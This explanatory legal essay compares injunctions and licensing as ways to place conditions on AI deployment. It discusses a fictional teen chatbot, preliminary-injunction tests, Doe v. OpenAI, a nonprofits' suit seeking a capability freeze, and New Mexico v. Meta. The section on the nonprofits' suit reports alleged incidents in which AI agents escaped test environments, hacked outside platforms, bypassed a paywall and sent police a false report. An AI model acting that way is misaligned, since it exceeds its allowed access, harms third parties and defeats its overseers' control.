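# Court Injunctions and Regulatory Licensing as Ways to Put Conditions on AI Deployment

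## What are the two ways to put conditions on an AI release?

Court injunctions and regulatory licensing are the two main legal ways to make a company add safeguards to an AI system before or while it offers the system to the public. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court. A license is government permission without which an activity is illegal. Both can require the same safeguards, such as an age check or a filter on dangerous requests. But a product that needs a license stays off the market until a regulator approves it, while a product whose maker faces only the risk of lawsuits stays on the market until a court acts.

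Both tools are much older than AI. Steven Shavell (2003) gives everyday examples in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*: a restaurant may not open until it passes a safety inspection, and a court may forbid an owner to keep ferocious dogs.

### What a court can do

A court acts on a dangerous product only when someone sues, such as an injured user or a state attorney general. The plaintiff has the burden of proof, which in most civil cases means showing that the claim is more likely true than not. Claims against AI developers will often rest on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which judges have mostly developed case by case. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone already has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A developer that carelessly builds,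 stores or releases a model may therefore have to pay damages for the harm that follows. Damages compensate for past harm, whereas an injunction governs what the company does next.

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs injunctions in American federal courts, and the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* reprints the current text. The quickest kind is a temporary restraining order (TRO), an emergency injunction lasting days or weeks. A judge can issue one without hearing from the company, but only if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before the company could be heard. An order issued that way expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it or the company agrees to more time. A preliminary injunction lasts until the court decides the case, and the company must have notice of the request.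 For either order, the plaintiff must pass a demanding legal test and post security, a sum to cover the company's losses if the order turns out to have been wrong. The federal government does not have to post security.

An injunction must also describe in reasonable detail the acts it requires or forbids, so a judge could not just order a company to make its chatbot safe. It binds the company, its staff and agents, and anyone acting in concert with them who knows of the order, so a rival whose chatbot has the same faults can keep selling it. A company that disobeys risks being held in contempt, which often means fines that grow until it complies. After a final judgment, the judge can also appoint someone else to do what the company failed to do, at the company's expense.

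Most disputes settle before that point. A consent decree is a settlement that a court approves and can enforce as its own order. The parties propose it together, and nobody has to prove the original accusation. A company that breaks the decree faces contempt. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, uses a similar tool. An FTC order is a settlement or decision that the agency issues or a court enters. The agency starts the case, and a company that later breaches the order owes civil penalties.

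A monitor is an outside person or firm that checks whether the company is complying with the conditions. Usually a judge or agency appoints the monitor under terms the parties have negotiated, and the company pays. The monitor can't punish anyone, but its report can give a plaintiff proof of a breach that they would otherwise have to find without help.

### What a regulator can do

Under a licensing law, a company must apply for permission before it can lawfully proceed, and it bears the burden of proof. If its evidence doesn't persuade the regulator, the application fails, even if nobody has shown that the activity is dangerous. The regulator can attach conditions to a license and can later suspend or revoke it. A company that operates without a license or violates its conditions breaks the law, and the government can fine it, or in some fields prosecute it, without showing that anyone was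 harmed.

Pre-market approval is a license for a product. The manufacturer submits evidence, typically test results, and the regulator reviews it before the first sale, as with new drugs. In American medical device law, the phrase also names a specific procedure, abbreviated PMA. A regulator that wants to withdraw a product after approving it generally bears the burden of proof and must present its own reasons and evidence, somewhat like a plaintiff.

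### One chatbot, two routes

Suppose a fictional company called Finch builds a companion chatbot for teenagers. The chatbot has no self-harm safeguard, so when a user writes about wanting to die, it stays in character and carries on the conversation.

If the law leaves the matter to lawsuits, Finch can launch whenever it likes. Some months later, a 15-year-old describes a plan to hurt herself, the chatbot plays along, and she ends up in hospital. Her parents find the conversations on her phone and sue. They have to show that Finch failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury, while Finch's lawyers argue that other things in the girl's life caused it. The claim would be even harder to win if she had suffered distress without physical injury. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should widen the duty of care to cover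 emotional injury where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, which implies that they don't reliably do so now.

The parents also ask for a preliminary injunction. Other teenagers keep using the chatbot while Finch gets notice and files its objections. If the parents succeed, the judge might order Finch to start detecting messages about self-harm and showing a crisis line in response by a fixed date. If Finch prefers to settle, a consent decree could set the same terms and appoint a monitor to test the chatbot every quarter with scripted messages. If Finch quietly removes the safeguard a year later, the parents go back to the judge and ask to have Finch held in contempt.

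Under a licensing law, Finch files an application before launch. The regulator requires test results for conversations about self-harm, and it refuses the application because Finch's results are bad or missing. Finch cannot sell to anyone, so it builds the safeguard, runs the tests again and reapplies. The regulator approves the new application on the condition that Finch report serious incidents and not weaken the safeguard without permission. If Finch breaks either condition, the regulator can suspend the license without the parents having to sue.

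Licensing looks clearly better in this story because a reviewer would think to ask about the missing safeguard. If the danger had been one nobody foresaw, such as the chatbot coaxing lonely users into giving up their friends, Finch might have won approval anyway, and the lawsuit would have been the first time anyone examined the problem. Licensing also keeps every harmless companion chatbot off the market while the regulator reviews it. When the evidence is too thin to persuade anyone either way, an unproven chatbot stays off the market under licensing but stays on sale where stopping it requires an injunction.

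### Shavell's four factors

Economists have a standard way of choosing between liability, meaning damages paid after harm, and safety regulation. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares the two on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that societies had, broadly, chosen sensibly by leaving everyday accidents mostly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

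An injunction differs from both of the approaches he compared. His 2003 chapter likens it to regulation because it can stop a dangerous act before harm occurs. The main difference, he writes, is that private parties seek injunctions, though he leaves aside those sought by public officials. So an injunction, like a license, requires the state to work out which precautions are right, but like a claim for damages, it depends on somebody noticing the danger and going to court.

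Shavell favors waiting for harm when companies understand a risk better than the state does, since harm is evidence of danger. When the state knows more, he favors stepping in early. An AI developer usually knows its model far better than any official, which counts against licensing. But the developer may fail to predict what the model will do after release, and an agency collecting incident reports from every developer could spot a pattern that no single company can see.

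**Ability to pay.** In Shavell's example, an act brings its author a gain of 50 and carries a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The threat of damages deters only someone with at least 500 to lose, because 10% of 500 is 50. A fine of 100 that is certain to be imposed for the act itself deters anyone with at least 50. A large AI developer can pay for one family's loss, so this factor does little to distinguish the two routes in the Finch case. It could not pay for a catastrophe, and a post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) gives this "judgment proof" problem as one of three main reasons why leading AI companies spend too little on safety. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that the company can pay for and that signal a larger danger, so that it pays in advance for the expected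 harm of a catastrophe. He concedes that existing punitive damages law is poorly suited to this. An injunction avoids the problem because it does not work by threatening the company's assets for past harm. Shavell suggests injunctions for firms that could do great damage and own little.

Some harms from AI may never lead to a lawsuit. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Finch's victim, by contrast, has a transcript. Damage to an election or to public information is even harder to sue over, because no single person has an injury that a court would readily recognize.

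**Administrative cost.** Courts spend money on tort cases only when something has gone wrong. Shavell guesses that policing all the careless conduct behind ordinary accidents would mean at least a thousand times as many cases. That is a strong argument against licensing every app that includes a chatbot, but a much weaker one against licensing frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable at the time), because only a handful of companies build them.

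Shavell also put the first three factors into a formal model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident causing harm *h*. Society does best when the company minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company with assets *y* and a probability *q* of being sued will instead minimize *x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)*, because it cannot lose more than it owns and may not be sued. A developer that could cause $1 billion of damage, but has only $200 million in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, will therefore choose its precautions as if the damage were $100 million.

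Regulation in the model is a standard of care that every company must meet before it may operate, in effect a license condition. Because the regulator cannot see each company's *h*, it sets one standard for all, at the level that suits a company of average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on care and riskier ones too little. Shavell's main result is that using liability and regulation together is generally best. Liability leads riskier companies to exceed the standard, so the regulator can set it lower than it would without liability. However, liability is enough by itself if companies can always pay damages and always face suit, and it adds nothing to regulation when they can pay very little or almost never face suit.

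The two systems also reinforce each other. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, and usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care. If Finch had violated a license condition on self-harm safeguards, the parents' case would have been much easier. Van der Merwe and his co-authors would still probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. They see tort law as a stopgap until regulation exists and a supplement afterwards.

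### Release, development and internal use

A condition on release was early enough for Finch's chatbot, which could hurt nobody until teenagers could use it, but some systems can do harm before release. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company's researchers prompting a powerful model to write a computer worm during internal testing. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. Requiring approval before sale would not have prevented this. A condition on development or internal use applies sooner, and might require secure test environments before training begins or limit what a model can do on the company's own network. The licensing regime that van der Merwe and colleagues describe could cover development as well as deployment.

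A judge can in principle enjoin conduct inside a laboratory too, but a plaintiff has to know about it first. Shavell explains the public enforcement of safety rules partly by the fact that ordinary people cannot walk into a nuclear plant or a restaurant's kitchen to inspect it, and they cannot inspect an AI company's internal systems either. Outsiders can see a public chatbot misbehave, but they will rarely learn of a careless experiment unless an employee speaks up or the law gives an inspector a right of entry. The stage before release matters even more for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer, because a later order to the developer cannot recall the copies.

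## When will a court restrict an AI product before trial?

A lawsuit over an AI system can take years to reach trial, so an injunction protects people early only if a judge will act on incomplete evidence. A plaintiff can ask for a temporary restraining order (TRO) or a preliminary injunction, and the chances of getting either depend mainly on how strong the case looks and on who would suffer more if the judge turned out to be wrong. In April 2026, four days after a woman sued OpenAI, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep her former boyfriend's account locked. That request was easy to grant under the usual tests. In November, four nonprofits asked the same court for one of the hardest orders to win under those tests, one that would stop five AI developers from building anything more capable than what they already had.

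### What a plaintiff has to show

Federal courts use the test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted the US Navy to protect whales and other marine mammals during sonar training off southern California. A lower court had ordered several precautions, including shutting the sonar down whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court threw out the conditions the Navy challenged. It held that plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win at trial, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the order is in the public interest. Irreparable harm is harm that money awarded later could not repair.

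The word "likely" matters most for AI. Lower courts had granted orders when irreparable harm was only possible, if the rest of the case was strong, but the Supreme Court called that too lenient. The federal appeals court that covers California and Hawaii still allows an order when the plaintiff has raised only "serious questions" about who should win, but only if the hardships tip sharply in the plaintiff's favor and irreparable harm is likely.

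California's state courts use a looser test. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), the emergency request in the ChatGPT case, describes the test using state precedent. The judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial, and compares the harm the plaintiff is likely to suffer without the order with the harm the defendant is likely to suffer under it. A strong showing on one factor can make up for a weak showing on the other. But in *Butt v. State of California* (1992), the state supreme court held that a plaintiff needs at least some possibility of winning, even if the comparison of harms strongly favors the plaintiff.

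California makes it easier for governments to get an order before trial. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county accused a waste disposal company of breaking local land-use rules. The California Supreme Court held that when a government body sues under a law that specifically allows injunctions, and shows a reasonable probability of winning, the judge should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then weighs the actual harms to both sides.

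California's Unfair Competition Law specifically allows injunctions, so the state's attorney general could invoke the presumption when suing an AI company under that law, but a private plaintiff could not. The presumption would probably help most with modest orders, since a company facing a ban on its main product could easily show grave harm. Federal agencies have no general equivalent. In a 2024 case involving Starbucks, the Supreme Court required the National Labor Relations Board to meet the ordinary *Winter* test.

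### Weighing the two possible mistakes

A judge who rules before trial can go wrong by refusing an order to a plaintiff who later wins, or by granting one to a plaintiff who later loses. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor, the federal appeals judge Richard Posner turned this into a formula. The judge should grant the order if

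P × H_p > (1 − P) × H_d

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, H_p is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and H_d is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants. The left side is the expected cost of wrongly refusing and the right side is the expected cost of wrongly granting. Rearranged, the rule is to grant when P is greater than H_d ÷ (H_p + H_d). Posner presented the formula as a summary of what judges already did. Judge Luther Swygert dissented, and predicted that lawyers would start dressing up their arguments in numbers. Most judges don't calculate anything, but the formula is a useful check on the reasoning.

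Suppose that leaving Finch's chatbot without a self-harm safeguard until trial would do $6 million of irreparable harm, and that taking it off the market would cost Finch $4 million. To get it taken off the market, the parents need a better than 40% chance of winning at trial, because 4 ÷ (6 + 4) is 0.4. If they ask only for a filter and a crisis line, which would cost Finch $200,000 and prevent the same harm, they need a chance of just over 3%. (Strictly, H_p covers only harm to the plaintiff, and a judge would count harm to other teenagers under the public interest.) A plaintiff who asks for less can therefore get an injunction with a much weaker case.

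The results are less stable when the feared harm is very large and very improbable. Suppose a plaintiff wants to halt a frontier model until trial, fearing that it will otherwise cause a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the halt would cost the developer $5 billion. The expected harm is $10 trillion multiplied by the chance of the catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe before trial | Expected harm | Chance of winning that the plaintiff needs |
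|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | 5% |

A plaintiff with a 30% chance of winning gets the order only if the estimate in the bottom row is right. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to pick the row, and the estimates of well-informed people span a wider range than the table does. The figures also assume that the order would remove all the risk. If developers outside the case would build equally dangerous models anyway, so that the order removed only a fifth of the risk, the expected harm it prevented in the middle row would fall to $2 billion and the plaintiff would need a 71% chance of winning.

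A federal judge may never weigh the size of an unlikely harm, because *Winter* requires the plaintiff to show that irreparable harm is likely. A catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance does not meet that requirement, however large it would be. California's test also refers to harm the plaintiff is "likely to sustain", but its sliding scale arguably leaves a judge more room to give weight to a remote disaster.

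### One locked account: *Doe v. OpenAI*

The April case did not have this uncertainty about scale. According to Edelson PC's application, Jane Doe's former boyfriend used ChatGPT heavily and came to believe he had cured sleep apnea. He had the chatbot write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and clients. OpenAI shut his account around August 28, 2025, after its safety systems flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. It upheld the ban when he appealed, then reversed that decision the next day. On November 13, Doe reported him as her stalker. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, by her account, took no action that she could see.

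In January 2026 police arrested the man on four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent and committed him to a mental health facility, but the state took too long to transfer him there, and on April 8 a court ordered his release.

Doe sued on April 9 and made her emergency request the next day. She asked the court to order OpenAI to block the man from all its products, stop him from opening new accounts, tell her if he tried to return, warn police and any other potential victims, and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI had already agreed to suspend the account while it reviewed the matter. Doe's lawyers replied that the company had suspended him once before and then let him back in.

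Judge Harold Kahn issued a TRO on April 13 requiring OpenAI to keep the account locked until May 6, when the court would decide whether to issue a longer-term injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI also had to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17. The account was already suspended, so the lock changed little that day, but OpenAI now risked contempt if it reinstated him. The April 13 reports mention no order to warn other potential victims, and they don't show whether the lock continued after the May 6 hearing.

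The balance of harms strongly favored Doe. She had received death threats, and her lawyers argued that suspending one account would not harm OpenAI. If the order cost the company $1,000 and spared Doe $1 million of harm, a court applying the formula would grant it if her chance of winning was above 0.1%.

Evidence offered for an emergency order can still mislead. Doe's lawyers cited a chat titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign that the man was planning violence. The law professor Eugene Volokh read the exhibits and, in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* on The Volokh Conspiracy, thought the title more likely referred to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. The man was not a party, so he could not dispute the lawyers' claim. OpenAI objected on free-speech grounds to cutting him off, but he could not make that objection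 himself.

The order did not change the product either. Doe alleges in her complaint that the design of GPT-4o, the model the man had used, encouraged his delusions, but her emergency request did not seek changes to that design. If she had asked the court to make OpenAI withdraw or retrain the model, the court would have had to weigh her request against OpenAI's revenue and the interests of millions of other users. An earlier plaintiff, Rebecca Trinidad, asked for something closer to that. She accused OpenAI of copyright infringement and other wrongs, and on July 18, 2025, she sought an emergency order that the company "cease and desist all infringing deployment". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied her request on July 31.

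### The nonprofits' suit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, filed the case. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the California statute that bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs cannot recover damages under that law, but they can ask for an injunction.

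The suit challenges five practices, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists:

- the recursive self-improvement of AI systems, meaning AI that builds better AI;
- the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- the deployment of advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers;
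- the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control.

No statute forbids most of these by name, so the plaintiffs also argue that the conduct is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. This wording closely follows California's statutory definition of a nuisance. If the conduct is a nuisance, it is unlawful, and an unlawful business practice violates the Unfair Competition Law.

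According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want an order barring each defendant from developing or deploying an AI system more capable than its most capable one on the day of filing. The order would also bar defendants from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research toward more capable ones. Existing products could stay on sale. The reports of the request mention no safety test that would lift the cap, so the cap is closer to a ban than to a license condition.

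As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled. The complaint asks for an injunction, but reports from the first two days mention no motion for a preliminary one. Without that motion, the companies can carry on until the case ends. California courts, like federal courts, require an applicant who wins a preliminary injunction to post a bond. The bond for a freeze on five of the largest AI developers could run to billions of dollars. Doe's lawyers could plausibly ask the judge to waive the bond for an order covering one suspended account.

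### Standing

To sue, a plaintiff needs standing, meaning enough of a personal stake in the dispute. An earlier attempt to restrict OpenAI failed for lack of standing. In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, asked a federal court to bar the company from offering its products in Hawaii until it could demonstrate comprehensive safety measures. In effect, he asked a judge to create a license requirement for one company in one state.

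The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* on September 17, 2025, because the harms Hunt feared to jobs, tourism and Hawaiian culture were too speculative and would affect him no more than any other resident. His expertise did not give him a personal stake. The judge also doubted that the order he requested would help, since companies with comparable systems could keep operating in Hawaii. She quoted a 2024 ruling in which another federal judge reminded plaintiffs worried about AI that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". She allowed Hunt to amend his complaint. On October 9, a federal judge in Hawaii ordered OpenAI to respond to a new request for an injunction, apparently in the same case, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

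The nonprofits have avoided much of this by suing in state court, where the federal rules on standing do not apply. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must instead have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state supreme court held that an organization can meet this requirement by spending money or staff time to respond to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the spending was not for the lawsuit. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to address the harms threatened by the companies' models. That kind of claim fits the rule in *Aetna*, but federal courts have been much less receptive to it since the Supreme Court held in 2024 that a group cannot "spend its way into standing".

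Moving the case to federal court would not necessarily help the companies. A federal judge who found that the nonprofits lacked federal standing would have to send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it. The nonprofits will still have to connect their spending to these defendants' practices, not to AI in general, but standing is probably the obstacle they are best prepared for.

### Proof of imminent harm

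Hunt's complaint contained many claims about what AI "could" or "may" do, and the judge repeatedly emphasized those words in her ruling. OpenAI had argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

The nonprofits answer that harm is already happening. Their complaint opens with a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked an outside platform, Hugging Face. It also alleges that AI agents attempted to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote count data. The July break-in will be hard to dispute. OpenAI acknowledged it, Hugging Face published its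 findings, and outside researchers investigated, as Hetzscholdt (2026) notes in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*.

These incidents could persuade a judge that more break-ins are likely, but they are much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is likely, and the freeze makes sense mainly as protection against a catastrophe. To link the two, the plaintiffs argue that today's systems are "the least capable they will ever be", and they quote the defendants' own leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. A paper from Google DeepMind described harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

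A company will struggle to dismiss its own chief executive's warnings as ignorant, but Amodei's 25% figure has no date attached, and a preliminary injunction covers only the period before trial. The complaint also quotes Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, saying that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but he said this in 2015, some months before OpenAI was founded. The complaint's quotation from Anthropic's share-sale filing may be more useful in court. In it, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If neither the company nor its insurers could pay, the harm would be irreparable because damages could not remedy it.

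Hetzscholdt finds the plaintiffs' evidence of control problems substantial but thinks the injunction they want is much harder to justify. He objects that they equate an incomplete understanding of AI models with an inability to control them, and he points out that aircraft and medicines are never fully predictable either. His comparison also gives the plaintiffs some support, because regulators must approve aircraft and new medicines before companies can sell them.

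### Abstention and primary jurisdiction

Under the doctrine of judicial abstention, California judges can decline to decide an unfair competition claim when they think another branch of government should handle the problem. Appeals courts have approved abstention where a judge would have to do an agency's job or settle complex economic policy, and where an injunction would be burdensome to supervise and better remedies exist. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a suit over whether nursing homes had enough staff, an appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to abstain. The judge would have had to work out nursing hours at each home, which the state health department was better equipped to do.

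Under the related doctrine of primary jurisdiction, a judge pauses a case so that a specialist agency can consider the technical questions first. In *Farmers Insurance Exchange v. Superior Court* (1992), the California Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the state's own unfair competition suit over good-driver discounts, so the suit had to wait for the insurance commissioner.

Primary jurisdiction looks like the weaker defense here. No American statute tasks an agency with approving frontier models for release, so the judge would have no obvious agency to refer the question to. Congress had not regulated the technology when the nonprofits sued. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on outside safety checks, but EconoTimes reports that it has no mandatory timeline or sanctions.

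Abstention is a greater danger to the suit. Whether the country should have more capable AI, and how soon, is a far more complex question of economic and security policy than nursing home staffing. The companies can argue that lawmakers who leave something unregulated have made a choice, and that California's legislature did act in 2025, when it required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but did not stop them from building better models. The nonprofits' best reply is that courts were stopping public nuisances long before there were agencies to do it, and that abstention makes sense only if somebody else can provide a remedy. Here, there may be nobody else with the power to grant what they want. That argument should carry some weight against the claim that a better forum exists, but it doesn't make the policy question any more suitable for a judge.

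### An order specific enough to obey

The nonprofits' cap is more specific than an order to make AI safe, since it has a fixed date and a simple prohibition. But the phrase "more capable" is ambiguous. A new model may be better at programming and worse at biology, and an unchanged model may do much more once engineers give it better tools. Each company's starting point would include systems it has never released, so the court would need secret evidence to establish the limit. The cap would also hold each developer at its own level, so Meta, for example, could not lawfully catch up with a product that a stronger rival was already selling. The ban on autonomous research raises a similar problem, because engineers already work with AI systems and the court would have to decide how much human direction is enough.

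The plaintiffs could offer a more precise definition. A company can check in advance whether it is within a limit on the computing power used in training, but better training methods can raise capability without more computing power. A fixed set of tests run by a monitor would measure something closer to what worries the plaintiffs, but would lead to disputes over the scores.

A judge can also grant less than the plaintiffs ask for. Florida, one of the states suing OpenAI, has asked the court to bar new models without outside oversight, and that motion was pending in mid-November. An even narrower order could forbid the companies to test hacking agents on machines with any route to the internet. That would respond to an incident OpenAI has acknowledged, burden the companies much less than a freeze, and make clear to engineers what to avoid.

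In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires a company to take a new step, such as building a safeguard, but not one that only forbids something. A freeze could therefore bind the companies while they appealed, whereas an order to add safeguards might have no effect until the appeal was over.

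## What can a court order after it finds a company at fault?

After a plaintiff wins, a court order can last for years and change more of a product than an earlier order could, because the judge no longer has to guess who is right. The order must still fit what the plaintiff proved, so the judge can make the company stop that harm and pay to repair it, but can't take over its product planning. On August 6, 2026, a New Mexico judge showed how far this power might go when he set rules for how Meta runs Facebook, Instagram and their AI chatbots for people in the state. He relied on public nuisance, a legal claim that Florida and the four nonprofits are also using against AI developers.

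### Public nuisance

The old public nuisance cases are about blocked roads, foul smells and bad water, which interfere with rights everyone shares. The usual remedy is abatement, which means ending the nuisance, so a judge can order changes to how something works. In 1974 the New Mexico Supreme Court upheld such an order against the city of Hobbs, whose sewage plant had contaminated the groundwater. The city had to treat its sewage better, lay new water lines and connect customers to them for free. An order to redesign an app follows the same logic. The state doesn't have to prove how each person was hurt or point to a statute that forbids a particular feature.

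New Mexico courts will enjoin a nuisance that hasn't happened yet only if it is "highly probable". If the danger is uncertain, the plaintiff has to wait for the harm and then sue for damages. Nuisance law is therefore much better suited to harms that AI products are already causing than to predicted catastrophes.

Courts have often refused to extend nuisance law from places to products. In 2019 an Oklahoma trial judge found that Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioid painkillers was a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay $465 million toward the state's addiction crisis. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). It reasoned that selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, even if the product injures many individuals, and that a manufacturer loses control of a product once it is sold. It also worried that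 manufacturers could remain liable forever, and it thought legislators should set opioid policy. Ohio's Supreme Court held in 2024 that the state's product liability statute rules out nuisance claims over the sale of products. But in *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), which California trial judges have to follow, a state appeals court upheld an order that made lead paint companies pay into a cleanup fund.

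Oklahoma's point about control is much weaker against an online service. Meta runs Instagram and OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers they control, so either company can change its product for every user overnight, which a pill maker can't do with pills in a medicine cabinet. The point is still strong for an open-weight model. The point about public rights is harder to answer, because a teenager's depression is a private injury, and many private injuries don't obviously add up to a public one.

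### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico sued Meta on December 5, 2023, and the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, split the trial in two. In the first part, a jury considered whether Meta had misled people about the safety of its platforms. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jurors counted violations by deciding how many minors in the state used the platforms because they had not been properly told of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. In March 2026 the jurors decided on 75,000 and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

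Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim himself in May. Meta's lawyers argued that a court can make a polluting factory stop its emissions and clean up the damage, but shouldn't close the factory or interfere with what it makes. Biedscheid agreed, and the comparison shaped the result. He treated Meta's platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution. He dealt with the problem of public rights by pointing to effects outside the apps, such as disrupted classrooms, full emergency rooms and police who couldn't keep up with reports of abuse.

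Meta's experts testified that studies don't definitively show that social media harms mental health, but Biedscheid preferred the state's experts. One of them, Zachary Ward, estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 who have a mental health concern would not have it without social media. He based that largely on a 2023 survey of students, adjusted for other influences, which is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. The figure also covers all social media, and teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram. Biedscheid still held Meta responsible because it had contributed substantially to the crisis, and he gave weight to school officials who said Instagram caused them the most trouble.

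He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treatment. The state had asked for $3.7 billion, as Salvatore (2026) reported in *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*. Its plan would have run for 15 years, but Biedscheid thought that would mean paying for harms that don't exist yet. He allowed five years and made a further reduction because other companies share the blame. The fund and the jury's penalty add up to $942 million, and Ortutay and Yu (2026) put Meta's profit for 2025 at about $60 billion, so the case cost the company roughly six days of profit. (In a separate case about misleading statements on privacy and other matters, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion on October 21, according to Hendricks (2026), in *No corporation is too powerful*.)

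The changes to the product may matter more than the money. For users in New Mexico, Meta must:

- limit minors to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram combined;
- turn off most push notifications for minors from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours;
- hide "like" counts from minors unless a parent agrees to show them;
- stop adults from messaging minors they aren't connected to, and never recommend a minor's account to an unconnected adult;
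- show minors a banner linking to safety information at least once a week, and adults at least once a month.

The 90-hour monthly limit is three hours a day. According to Meta's data, the heaviest 1% of the state's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, or about 145 hours a month. The limit will cut their use sharply, but most teenagers will probably never reach it.

The chatbot terms require Meta to "prohibit and prevent" users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its AI chatbots, and to prevent adults from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. Meta had told the court how often teenagers get around its age checks. It still claimed to be surprised that people weren't using the chatbots as instructed, but Biedscheid thought the misuse was entirely predictable.

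The judge set no test or error rate for the chatbots, so a single bad conversation is arguably a breach, and a chatbot that words its answers differently each time will probably produce a few. The word "discuss", read literally, also covers an adult describing abuse she suffered as a child. A judge would probably not punish Meta for allowing that, but Meta might block such conversations to be safe. The chatbot terms don't mention self-harm, so a chatbot like Finch's could comply with them and still play along with a teenager's plan to hurt herself.

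The order lasts five years, and Meta must file a public progress report every June 30 and December 31. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for introducing the changes. Meta promised to appeal, but no filed appeal or stay appears to have been reported by early December 2026. If Meta does appeal and posts a bond, the five years stop running until the appeal ends, so litigation would not use up the period.

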